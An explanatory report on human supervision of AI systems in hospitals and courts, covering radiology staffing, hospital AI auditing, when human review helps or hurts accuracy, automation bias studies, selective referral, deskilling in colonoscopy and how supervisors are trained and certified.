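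In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. But US radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, according to Deena Mousa in *Works in Progress*. *The New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, increased its radiology staff by 55% between 2016 and 2025, to more than 400. Hinton told the *Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

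Rising demand for scans explains the growth in radiologist numbers better than the work of supervising AI does. The Royal College of Radiologists' census of the UK workforce found that the number of consultant radiologists rose by 4.7% in 2024, while demand for CT and MRI scans rose by about 8%. If checking AI had driven the hiring, radiologists would have spent more time on each scan, and their numbers would have grown faster than the number of scans. Instead, the number of scans per radiologist rose by about 3%.

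These figures don't show that AI made radiologists faster either. The college estimated that the UK had 29% fewer radiologists than it needed, and hospitals coped partly by paying for overtime and sending scans to outside companies.

AI also affects only part of the job. In a study of three Canadian hospitals, radiologists spent about 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as supervising scans, performing procedures, teaching and talking to other doctors. If AI halved interpretation time, it would save 18% of a radiologist's hours. Demand growing at 8% a year would absorb that saving in under three years. Many of the tools detect only one problem, such as a bleed in the brain, so a radiologist still has to examine the rest of the scan.

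Legal requirements for a radiologist's signature probably protect some jobs. In 2022, European regulators cleared software called ChestLink to report on healthy-looking chest X-rays without a radiologist. If hospitals used such software widely, they would need fewer people for routine X-rays. But neither the protected jobs nor the posts hospitals added because they had more scans to read are new supervisory jobs.

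### Hospital staff who monitor AI

A hospital also needs someone to check whether an AI system works on its own patients. In a 2021 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Wong and colleagues tested a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The tool missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Its accuracy was well below what its developer, Epic, had reported.

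A tool can also get worse after a hospital installs it. Parikh and colleagues found in 2022 that during the pandemic, when patterns of care changed, an algorithm for predicting deaths among cancer patients became 7 percentage points worse at identifying who would die.

The people who monitor these systems keep a list of every AI tool in use, test new ones on local records, and watch for changes in accuracy or in the number of alerts. They also compare results between groups of patients, investigate complaints from staff and recommend switching a tool off if it fails. This system-level auditing combines clinical knowledge with statistics. Karandeep Singh, a kidney specialist and the senior researcher on the sepsis study, later became chief health AI officer at UC San Diego Health.

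Hospitals do a fair amount of this work, but they don't always hire for it. According to the US government's health technology office, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in their electronic records in 2024, and about four in five of those evaluated or monitored it after installation. They mostly gave the job to committees, department heads and existing technology staff. In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance recommending continuous monitoring.

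There is no national count of dedicated monitoring posts. The Mayo Clinic's radiology department had an AI team of 40 people in 2025, according to *The New York Times*, but many of them build tools, so not all 40 can be counted as supervisors. The department used more than 250 AI models, far more than an ordinary hospital does.

The time each audit takes is a better basis for an estimate. Lu and colleagues (2022) recorded 115 hours of staff time spent checking two models at Stanford for reliability and fairness, or about 58 hours each. A hospital that audited 20 models this way every year would need 1,150 hours, or 0.7 of a full-time employee. For 250 models, it would need nine full-time employees. Software could automate many of the calculations, but staff would still need time to investigate bad results, and daily monitoring would add to these figures.

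In England, a national safety standard already requires every NHS organisation that introduces health software, with or without AI, to have a clinical safety officer, who does part of this work. The officer is a registered clinician trained in risk management who tracks what could go wrong and approves the safety case before staff use the system. England has roughly 200 NHS hospital and service trusts. If each had one officer who spent a day a week on AI, the 200 officers would do the work of only 40 full-time staff, and most would already be on the payroll.

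## How often human supervisors catch AI errors

Human supervisors catch some AI errors, but they also overrule correct decisions. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions and 100 of them are wrong. A supervisor who catches 60% of the errors but wrongly overrides 5% of the 9,900 correct decisions fixes 60 errors and adds 495, so the total rises from 100 to 535. Experiments suggest that real reviewers often have this problem, although sending them fewer and better-chosen cases can reduce it.

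### When review does more good than harm

The result depends on e, the share of AI decisions that are wrong; c, the share of those errors that the supervisor corrects; and f, the share of correct decisions that the supervisor wrongly overrides. Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f

which is the same as

e > f / (c + f)

For the supervisor above, the break-even point is 0.05 / 0.65, or 7.7%, so review helps only if the AI is wrong more often than that. The table gives the results per 10,000 decisions for this supervisor with different AI systems.

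| AI error rate | Errors without review | Errors fixed | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 6 | 500 | 504 |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 495 | 535 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 600 | 450 | 850 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,200 | 400 | 1,200 |

A supervisor who is useful with a poor AI can therefore become harmful as the AI improves, even without getting worse at the job. If the AI is wrong in 1% of decisions, a supervisor who catches 60% of those errors must override no more than about 0.6% of correct decisions to break even.

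Counting errors treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they seldom are. Let M be the harm from a wrong AI decision that takes effect, O the harm from overriding a correct one, and k the cost of one review. Review is then worthwhile if

e × c × M > (1 − e) × f × O + k

Suppose a wrongly renewed prescription does $1,000 of harm on average and a needless refusal costs $20 in delay and phone calls. In the opening example, review prevents $60,000 of harm and causes $9,900, a net benefit of about $5 per decision. A doctor's three-minute check, at $6, would therefore cost slightly more than it saves. In a bail court, O is much larger, because overriding a correct recommendation to release someone puts that person in jail.

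Some overrides that look like mistakes are sensible precautions. If missing a disease is nine times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up, a doctor should order the follow-up whenever the chance of disease is above 10%. Most of those patients will turn out to be healthy, and a simple tally would count each of their follow-ups as a mistake.

### Why supervisors miss errors

The argument that people make poor supervisors of machines goes back to *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper on industrial control rooms by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Designers automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operators lose their skills through lack of practice, yet must take over when something unusual goes wrong, which is when the work is hardest. The rest of the time, they watch for rare faults. Bainbridge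 cited research suggesting that even a motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Margondai and colleagues cite more recent work that found the same problems in office jobs where people now check AI-written text instead of writing their own.

Automation bias makes a supervisor miss errors even while paying attention. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced,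 accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment shows that a trusted suggestion can badly mislead even experts, though it probably overstates the danger, since radiologists would soon stop trusting a real tool that was wrong 30% of the time.

People also miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. In a 2013 study, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in a session where half the images showed cancer, they missed 12%. If the same is true of AI errors, c falls as e falls, and the top rows of the table above overstate the supervisor's performance.

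People also miss more when they are rushed. In a small 2015 study by Sokolovskaya and colleagues, five radiologists made major misses in 6 of 60 scans at their normal speed and in 16 of 60 when they read about twice as fast.

Finally, a supervisor needs some basis for disagreeing with the AI. A judge who sees a risk score without the defendant's circumstances can only accept it or guess. The remote agent who gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus had a milder version of this problem, because remote agents see the street only through the car's cameras.

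### Radiologists who saw AI predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested how experts use AI advice in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They hired 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients. Each time, the radiologists saw the X-ray with an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease, with the patient's clinical history, with both or with neither. The study used the pooled opinion of five chest specialists as the right answer.

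The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did help. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and got worse when the AI was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

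Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine two pieces of evidence:

log(final odds) = b × log(weight of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would have b and d equal to 1, and would count only what the AI's prediction added to what they already knew. The radiologists' d was close to 1 and their b was lower, so they gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read. Suppose a faint shadow makes a radiologist 60% sure of a disease, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. The AI's prediction is based on the same shadow and also favours disease by 1.5 to 1. Multiplying the two gives odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69%, but the prediction added no new information, so the radiologist should still be 60% sure.

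Paying some of the radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference to these results, so telling supervisors to try harder is unlikely to help much. Using the AI slowed the radiologists down by about 4%. The algorithm dates from 2019 and analyzed only the image, so a hospital's current software might do better, but the radiologists' errors in reasoning don't obviously depend on the software.

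### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' g, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI help did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

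The result depended mostly on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both, with an average effect size of 0.46. When the AI did better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's, with an average effect size of 0.54. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

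In over 95% of the systems, the person had the final say, as supervisors do. But the findings varied enormously between experiments, many of the participants were students or online workers, and most of the experiments predate today's language models. Newer trials with doctors have had similar results. Margondai and colleagues cite one in which the median diagnostic score was 76% for physicians who used GPT-4, 74% for those who didn't, and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

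This pattern is discouraging for jobs supervising AI. Human supervisors add most while the AI is worse than they are at making the decision, and organisations will generally want to automate decisions once the AI is better.

### Planted errors from language models

Researchers have begun to test directly what happens when a language model misleads a professional. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI critically, diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

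Physicians who received sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice on three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from those three cases, it was about 28 points on each. The physicians had 75 minutes for the six cases, more time than many doctors get in a clinic, so lack of time can't fully explain the gap.

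*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested physicians with errors an AI had made on its own. Forty-six physicians answered a total of 736 dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing the AI's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

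The same figures look worse if the physicians are treated as supervisors of the AI. The paper's counts imply that the AI was right on 644 of the 736 answers, or 87.5%. The physicians rejected 31 of its 92 errors, so c was 34%. They ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where the AI was right, so f was 10%. Review by these physicians would therefore have raised the number of wrong answers from 92 to 128. At those rates, review would have helped only if the AI had been wrong more than 24% of the time. However, a written exam question probably gives the AI an advantage, because a doctor with a real patient can examine the skin and ask about its history.

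Citations that seemed to support the AI's wrong answers made those answers more persuasive. Physicians kept a correct answer in 23 of 25 cases where they judged that none of the citations supported the AI's wrong answer, but in 8 of 23 where at least one seemed to. The samples are tiny, but the gap is very large. This matters for tools such as the AI clerk in Los Angeles, which relies on traceable sources to make checking easier.

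Results from more realistic settings are somewhat better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which the AI gave pathologists a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 observations. Twelve observations met the paper's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer, which is 0.2% of the total but equal to a tenth of the AI's errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real clinics in which researchers could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's report from the notes of those who didn't. The doctors evidently weren't copying the chatbot wholesale, but the comparison didn't measure how many of its errors they noticed.

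### The case against mandatory oversight

Laws that require human oversight usually assume that people can provide it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines that assumption in 41 policy documents, 23 of them enacted or proposed laws. Some of these policies restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, while others let officials depart from the algorithm or require "meaningful" oversight.

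Green argues that all of these approaches fail. Organizations can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a token reviewer. Officials with real discretion often use it badly, as most of the bail judges who overrode a risk algorithm did. Policies that call for meaningful oversight don't define it, but they tend to require that reviewers understand the algorithm, weigh all the relevant information and have the authority to disagree. But having that authority doesn't make reviewers' overrides accurate, explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify.

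Green's more serious objection is that the requirement makes flawed systems acceptable. An agency that might struggle to defend an unreliable algorithm that ran without human review can point to the official who has the final say. If the algorithm then does harm, the blame moves from the managers who chose it to a front-line worker with little power, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone. Some official guidance treats frequent agreement with the algorithm as a sign that the oversight isn't real, which encourages reviewers to override it more often. In the opening example, more overrides of the same quality would mean more errors. If an algorithm needs that many corrections, Green writes, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

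Green would require agencies to justify each algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and then to obtain public approval. This is a good rule for buying a system, but it does less for someone whose file the system has confused with another person's. That person still needs a human with the power to correct the mistake. Green's survey also predates modern language models, and not all the evidence it cites is bad. Staff at a child-welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

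### Better-designed review

Defenders of human oversight can reply that these results come from giving people the wrong cases under the wrong conditions. The best test of that reply is a study of selective referral, in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and a person decides the rest. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), members of the US public judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true. Under selective referral, people decided only the statements with an estimate between roughly a third and two-thirds.

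| Who decided | Correct | Average human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People who saw the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | None |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without AI | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who saw its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Selective referral did better than every other arrangement and took less than half the human time of a full review. It did better partly because people handled cases badly when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was completely unsure, but still overruled it too often. But the advantage may not last. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best mixture of people and AI would be barely more accurate than the AI alone.

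Referral can help even the supervisor in the opening example reduce errors. Suppose the AI refers its 500 least certain decisions, and these contain 50 of its 100 errors. The supervisor fixes 30 of the errors and wrongly changes about 22 of the 450 correct decisions, leaving 92 errors instead of 535. But nobody reviews the other 50 errors. Referral also depends on the AI being uncertain when it is likely to be wrong, and Margondai and colleagues cite evidence that language models are often overconfident.

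Asking supervisors to reach their own judgement before they see the AI's answer is a popular safeguard, but the evidence for it is weaker. The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues did this and still gave up correct answers when the AI's citations looked convincing. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and co-authors that tested the AI as both a first and a second opinion. Doctors did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not necessarily do better than the AI alone. Judging first keeps supervisors in practice, but it takes as long as doing the work without AI, so most of the saving is lost.

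Warnings attached to individual outputs look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1 with planted errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a red, amber or green light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9. Other AI systems did much of the error detection, and a green light on an error they all missed could make a physician less careful.

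Employers can insert test cases to measure supervisors without changing what they do. Margondai and colleagues recommend adding known errors to the queue and recording how many the supervisors catch. If a supervisor reviews 100 decisions a day and two are planted errors, the employer has 50 tests after 25 working days. A supervisor who catches 30 of them has a measured catch rate of 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The employer also needs cases with known correct answers to measure f, which is the more damaging rate when the AI is good. Evans and co-authors' mammogram study shows that a hospital can insert test cases during normal work. Planting errors also makes errors more frequent, which might keep supervisors more alert, but the software must reliably remove the planted cases before anyone acts on them.

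Workload limits address the speed problem that Sokolovskaya and colleagues found, and the limit on slides in cancer laboratories shows that a regulator can set them. Extra time won't be enough by itself, since the physicians in Pakistan had over 12 minutes per case and the planted errors still lowered their scores.

### Safety or someone to blame

How much a human supervisor improves safety depends on what they know and which cases they see. A radiologist with the patient's history, or a judge who has heard from the defendant, has information the AI may lack and a real chance of correcting it. A person who checks every output of an AI more accurate than they are, using only the information the AI had, will probably make its decisions worse on average. If the employer also sets a pace too fast for careful reading, the job mainly provides someone to blame for errors.

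Supervisors can contribute more than accuracy. The surgeon at a waterjet console has to stop the machine and treat the patient if something goes wrong, and none of these experiments tested that. The experiments also measured average accuracy, while a supervisor may be worth paying to catch one catastrophic error a year. To know whether supervisors catch such errors, the employer would have to plant some and check.

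Some of the improvements reduce the number of jobs and others increase it. Selective referral cut human time by more than half, whereas workload limits, unaided first judgements and test cases require more of it. Margondai and colleagues propose that regulators set standards for results, such as the share of errors that supervisors detect, instead of requiring a certain number of staff. A hospital that had to prove its reviewers caught 80% of planted errors, with few false overrides, might hire more reviewers. If it couldn't afford enough of them to meet the standard, it would have to improve the AI or stop using it.

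## The skills supervisors need and how they are acquired

To catch AI errors without overriding correct decisions, a supervisor usually needs to know the field well. People have mostly gained that knowledge by doing the routine work that AI is now taking over, so courts and hospitals may depend on skills that fewer people get the chance to learn. The evidence for a coming shortage is mixed. Prospects have worsened for young workers in jobs exposed to AI, but economists disagree about why, and studies conflict on whether doctors lose skills by using AI.

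### Four parts of the skill

Good supervision combines four abilities, and a person can be strong in one and weak in another.

| Ability | Example in a court | Example in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the field | Noticing that a draft ruling leaves out a contrary case | Noticing that a renewed dose is too high for a patient with failing kidneys |
| Knowing how the system fails | Expecting a language model to argue fluently for the wrong side | Knowing which kinds of patient a diagnostic tool handles badly |
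| Deciding when to check | Reading in full the three cases on which the ruling depends | Opening the whole record of a patient who takes blood thinners |
| Overruling the system | Releasing a defendant despite a high risk score | Stopping a robot before it clips the wrong tube |

Knowledge of the field takes the longest to acquire. Supervisors of older software often needed less of it, because that software either gave a correct answer or visibly failed, as Xu and colleagues point out.

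Knowledge of how a system fails is quicker to learn, but it is very specific and goes out of date when the developer changes the model. For example, some software looks for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, during a colonoscopy (a camera examination of the bowel). Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* that one such product may miss abnormal tissue in patients with inflammatory bowel disease, because its training images may not have prepared it for how that tissue looks. A January 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging*, recommends teaching doctors the typical errors of the systems they use. That is sensible, but the physicians in Pakistan who had 20 hours of training in using AI critically still did worse when ChatGPT gave them wrong advice.

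Deciding which work to check can matter as much as checking it carefully. Suppose a research attorney has ten hours to check 200 AI-written memos. Fifty concern unusual points of law, and 20% of those contain a serious error, compared with 2% of the other 150, so there are 13 errors. Spending three minutes on each memo might catch 30% of them, or about four. Spending ten minutes on each of the unusual memos might catch 90% of the ten errors in that group, or nine, and would leave 100 minutes to skim the rest.

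Supervisors need confidence and some protection from blame to overrule the system, but they can also overrule it too readily, as most of the bail judges who overrode a risk algorithm did. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors may benefit little from polyp-detection software partly because they dislike it. Some found its alert sound disturbing.

### The missing juniors

Catalini and colleagues call the supply problem the "missing junior loop". Routine work turns beginners into experts, so an employer that automates it saves money now but has fewer people who can check the AI later. A single employer has little reason to prevent this if it expects to hire experts trained elsewhere.

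The shortage would arrive slowly. Suppose a country has 1,000 experts in some field, who train for ten years and then work for 25, so 40 retire each year. If the intake of trainees falls from 40 a year to 32, the number of experts stays the same for ten years, because everyone who qualifies in that time started before the cut. After that, the country loses eight experts a year, leaving 920 by 20 years after the cut and eventually 800. This is a shortage only if the country still needs more than 800, which depends on how good AI has become by then.

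Courts could face a similar delay. California requires new trial judges to have been state bar members or judges for ten years, so a lawyer who can't find a first job in 2026 will be missing from the pool of candidates in the late 2030s.

### Hiring in occupations exposed to AI

The best-known figures on junior employment come from the US payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. From November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The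 gap had been 15% a year earlier.

Experienced workers still had no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where AI tends to do people's tasks for them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for each occupation's education requirements, and some of the differences between occupations exposed to AI and others began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. A summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, attributes that discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, so the 19% figure is an especially poor guide to hiring in hospitals and courts.

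Other American data show a similar but weaker pattern. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a national household survey and found a relative decline of roughly 12%, although the number of young people in exposed jobs had hardly changed. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, described an analysis of job advertisements which found that the entry-level share in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, but almost unchanged in the wider economy.

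Several studies dispute that AI is responsible. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that advertisements for junior and senior roles in highly exposed occupations have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, months before ChatGPT's launch. ProMarket attributes the overall fall in Swedish job advertisements to higher interest rates, though it accepts that AI is changing who gets hired. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, by Humlum and Vestergaard, linked Danish surveys of chatbot use to official employment records and ruled out effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch.

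The most recent test, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), found no significant rise in unemployment among 2026 graduates that summer, even after counting those who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. This is reassuring about unemployment but less so about training, because a law graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed but isn't learning to spot a bad legal argument.

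Junior hiring in occupations exposed to AI has probably weakened in the United States, but nobody knows how much of this is due to AI. Medicine may be better protected than law because its training places depend heavily on public funding. The United States had a record number of these places in 2025, so a young radiologist may have less trouble finding a training post than getting enough practice at reading scans without AI.

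### Colonoscopy without the AI

Experts could also lose skills they already have. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the most widely cited evidence. Four Polish centres introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. It was on some days and off others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. Its 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

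Before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it was introduced, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI (22.4%). The true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and differences in the patients' age and sex did not explain it.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the doctors' increased workload could account for the drop. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382.

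The later colonoscopies that used AI are another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also below the original 28.4%, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Busier doctors or healthier patients would lower detection with or without AI, whereas a loss of unaided skill should mainly lower detection without it.

Pedersen and colleagues ran a larger test in Norway, with 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

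| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after using AI than before. But the trial doesn't rule out deskilling, because its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill may be temporary.

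A Japanese study fits that explanation less well. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Okumura and colleagues, followed a hospital that put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years. Doctors there also alternated between working with and without AI, yet their detection rate without it did not decline. They may have improved with experience over those years, which could have hidden a small loss of skill.

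Losing some unaided skill may be acceptable if the AI is nearly always available. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports on US veterans' hospitals chosen at random to receive polyp-detection software. Their adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9%, while the rate at the other hospitals barely changed. Suppose using AI raises doctors' detection rate by 4.2 points when the software is on and, as in the Polish study, lowers it by 6 points when the software is off. Their overall rate would still rise as long as the software was off for less than about 41% of colonoscopies. Losing skill matters more for a supervisor who has to notice when the AI is wrong, because that task always depends on unaided skill.

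AI might even help trainees. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues found that doctors who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than those who had trained conventionally. The study had only six doctors, so chance could easily explain the difference.

### Simulators and regular checks

Airlines have regularly retested their pilots for decades. A captain at a US airline must pass a proficiency check at least once a year, usually in a simulator, and complete a second check or a simulator course about halfway between annual checks. The examiner can simulate an engine or instrument failure without warning. A pilot who doesn't pass can't fly passengers until they retrain and pass.

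Simulators also reveal which skills fade. In a 2014 study in *Human Factors*, Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft well by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. If the same is true of judges and doctors, checks should test their reasoning at least as much as their handling of the equipment.

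A hospital could copy the airlines by listing the ways its surgical robot might fail, staging one of those failures without warning on a model patient, and timing how long the surgeon takes to stop the machine and control the bleeding. A surgeon who did badly would retrain before supervising the robot again. A court could test a research attorney with a mock case file and an AI draft that omits the decisive precedent.

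Two eight-hour days of training a year would take only 1% of a 1,600-hour working year. For 1,000 supervisors, that is the equivalent of ten full-time jobs, plus the instructors' time. Writing training cases with a known right answer is harder than finding the time. Such cases are easy to write for dangerous combinations of medicines but very hard to write for bail decisions, on which good judges may disagree.

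### Test images and unaided cases

Airport baggage screeners get some of their practice during ordinary work. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags the bag, they immediately see a message that the threat was fictional. If they miss it, they see a message that they missed a threat and where it was. The employer also gets a record of which threats each person tends to miss.

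European Union rules count airport screeners' practice on simulated threat images as their regular image training only if the software has at least 6,000 images, since people soon learn to recognise a small set. A court or hospital that planted errors to test its reviewers would also need to keep those errors up to date, because a reviewer who had practised on invented citations from a 2024 model might be good at finding a mistake that newer models seldom make.

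Doctors who read mammograms for the British screening programme regularly work through test sets of 60 difficult cases, separate from their live work, and compare their answers with their colleagues'. A hospital could adapt these sets for supervisors by adding an AI's reading to each image and making some of the readings wrong.

Reserving some real cases for unaided work is another way to keep people in practice, but the colonoscopy studies give it only weak support. In Poland, adenoma detection fell even though 47% of the later colonoscopies were unaided, while in Japan about half were unaided and detection didn't fall. Reserved cases can also harm patients. If AI raises detection by 4.2 percentage points, a hospital that did 1,000 of its 10,000 colonoscopies without it would find adenomas in about 42 fewer people. An attorney who writes one memo in ten from scratch takes up some of the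 court's time but puts nobody's health at risk.

US rules on mammography show how a regulator could require practice. A doctor must interpret at least 960 examinations every two years to stay qualified. The rules do not require doctors to interpret any of these unaided, but a regulator could add that requirement.

### Paying people to learn

None of these methods helps someone who never gets a first job. Courts and hospitals could create training posts in which juniors do by hand some of the work that AI could do, and a senior colleague compares the results.

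Suppose a trainee attorney costs a court $120,000 a year and spends half of their time on such work. The training costs $60,000 a year, or $180,000 over three years. If half of the trainees then leave for other employers, the court has paid $360,000 for each one who stays. Another court could hire a trained attorney by offering a slightly higher salary, so few courts would volunteer to train them. In the United States, Medicare partly solves this problem for medicine by giving teaching hospitals money towards the cost of training doctors.

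Employers can also choose which tasks to give the AI. In Xu and colleagues' model, automating junior work raises the knowledge a junior needs, but using AI to help senior staff answer questions lets a firm hire juniors who know less, because help is cheaper. A court might therefore train more people if its AI helps senior attorneys explain the law than if it writes the first draft of every memo.

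Even juniors who keep their jobs may learn different skills. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), a study of software engineering, argues that AI is changing junior roles and the skills they require, regardless of how much of the decline in hiring it caused. A junior who spends all day approving AI drafts may not gain the experience the job used to provide.

### What the certificates test

The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to have competent supervisors but doesn't define competence, so employers may be tempted to rely on certificates. The best-known certificates cover how organisations should manage AI. The privacy association IAPP launched its AI Governance Professional certificate in 2024, with a multiple-choice exam on how AI works, the laws that apply to it, and how to govern its development and use. ISACA, an association for technology auditors, followed in 2025 with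 a multiple-choice exam in AI auditing for people who already hold a recognised audit qualification. Other organisations teach people to audit a company against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

These qualifications are reasonable for someone who audits whole systems, but they don't show that the holder can find an unmarked error in a stack of prescriptions, let alone at the end of a long shift. There are no official statistics on how many people hold them, and a total would include many lawyers, consultants and privacy officers who never review an individual decision.

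Medical bodies have begun to write more specific courses. Pedersen and colleagues report that the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy recently published a curriculum for using AI safely. A doctor who completes a course like this should know the relevant risks, but an employer would still have to measure how many errors that doctor catches.

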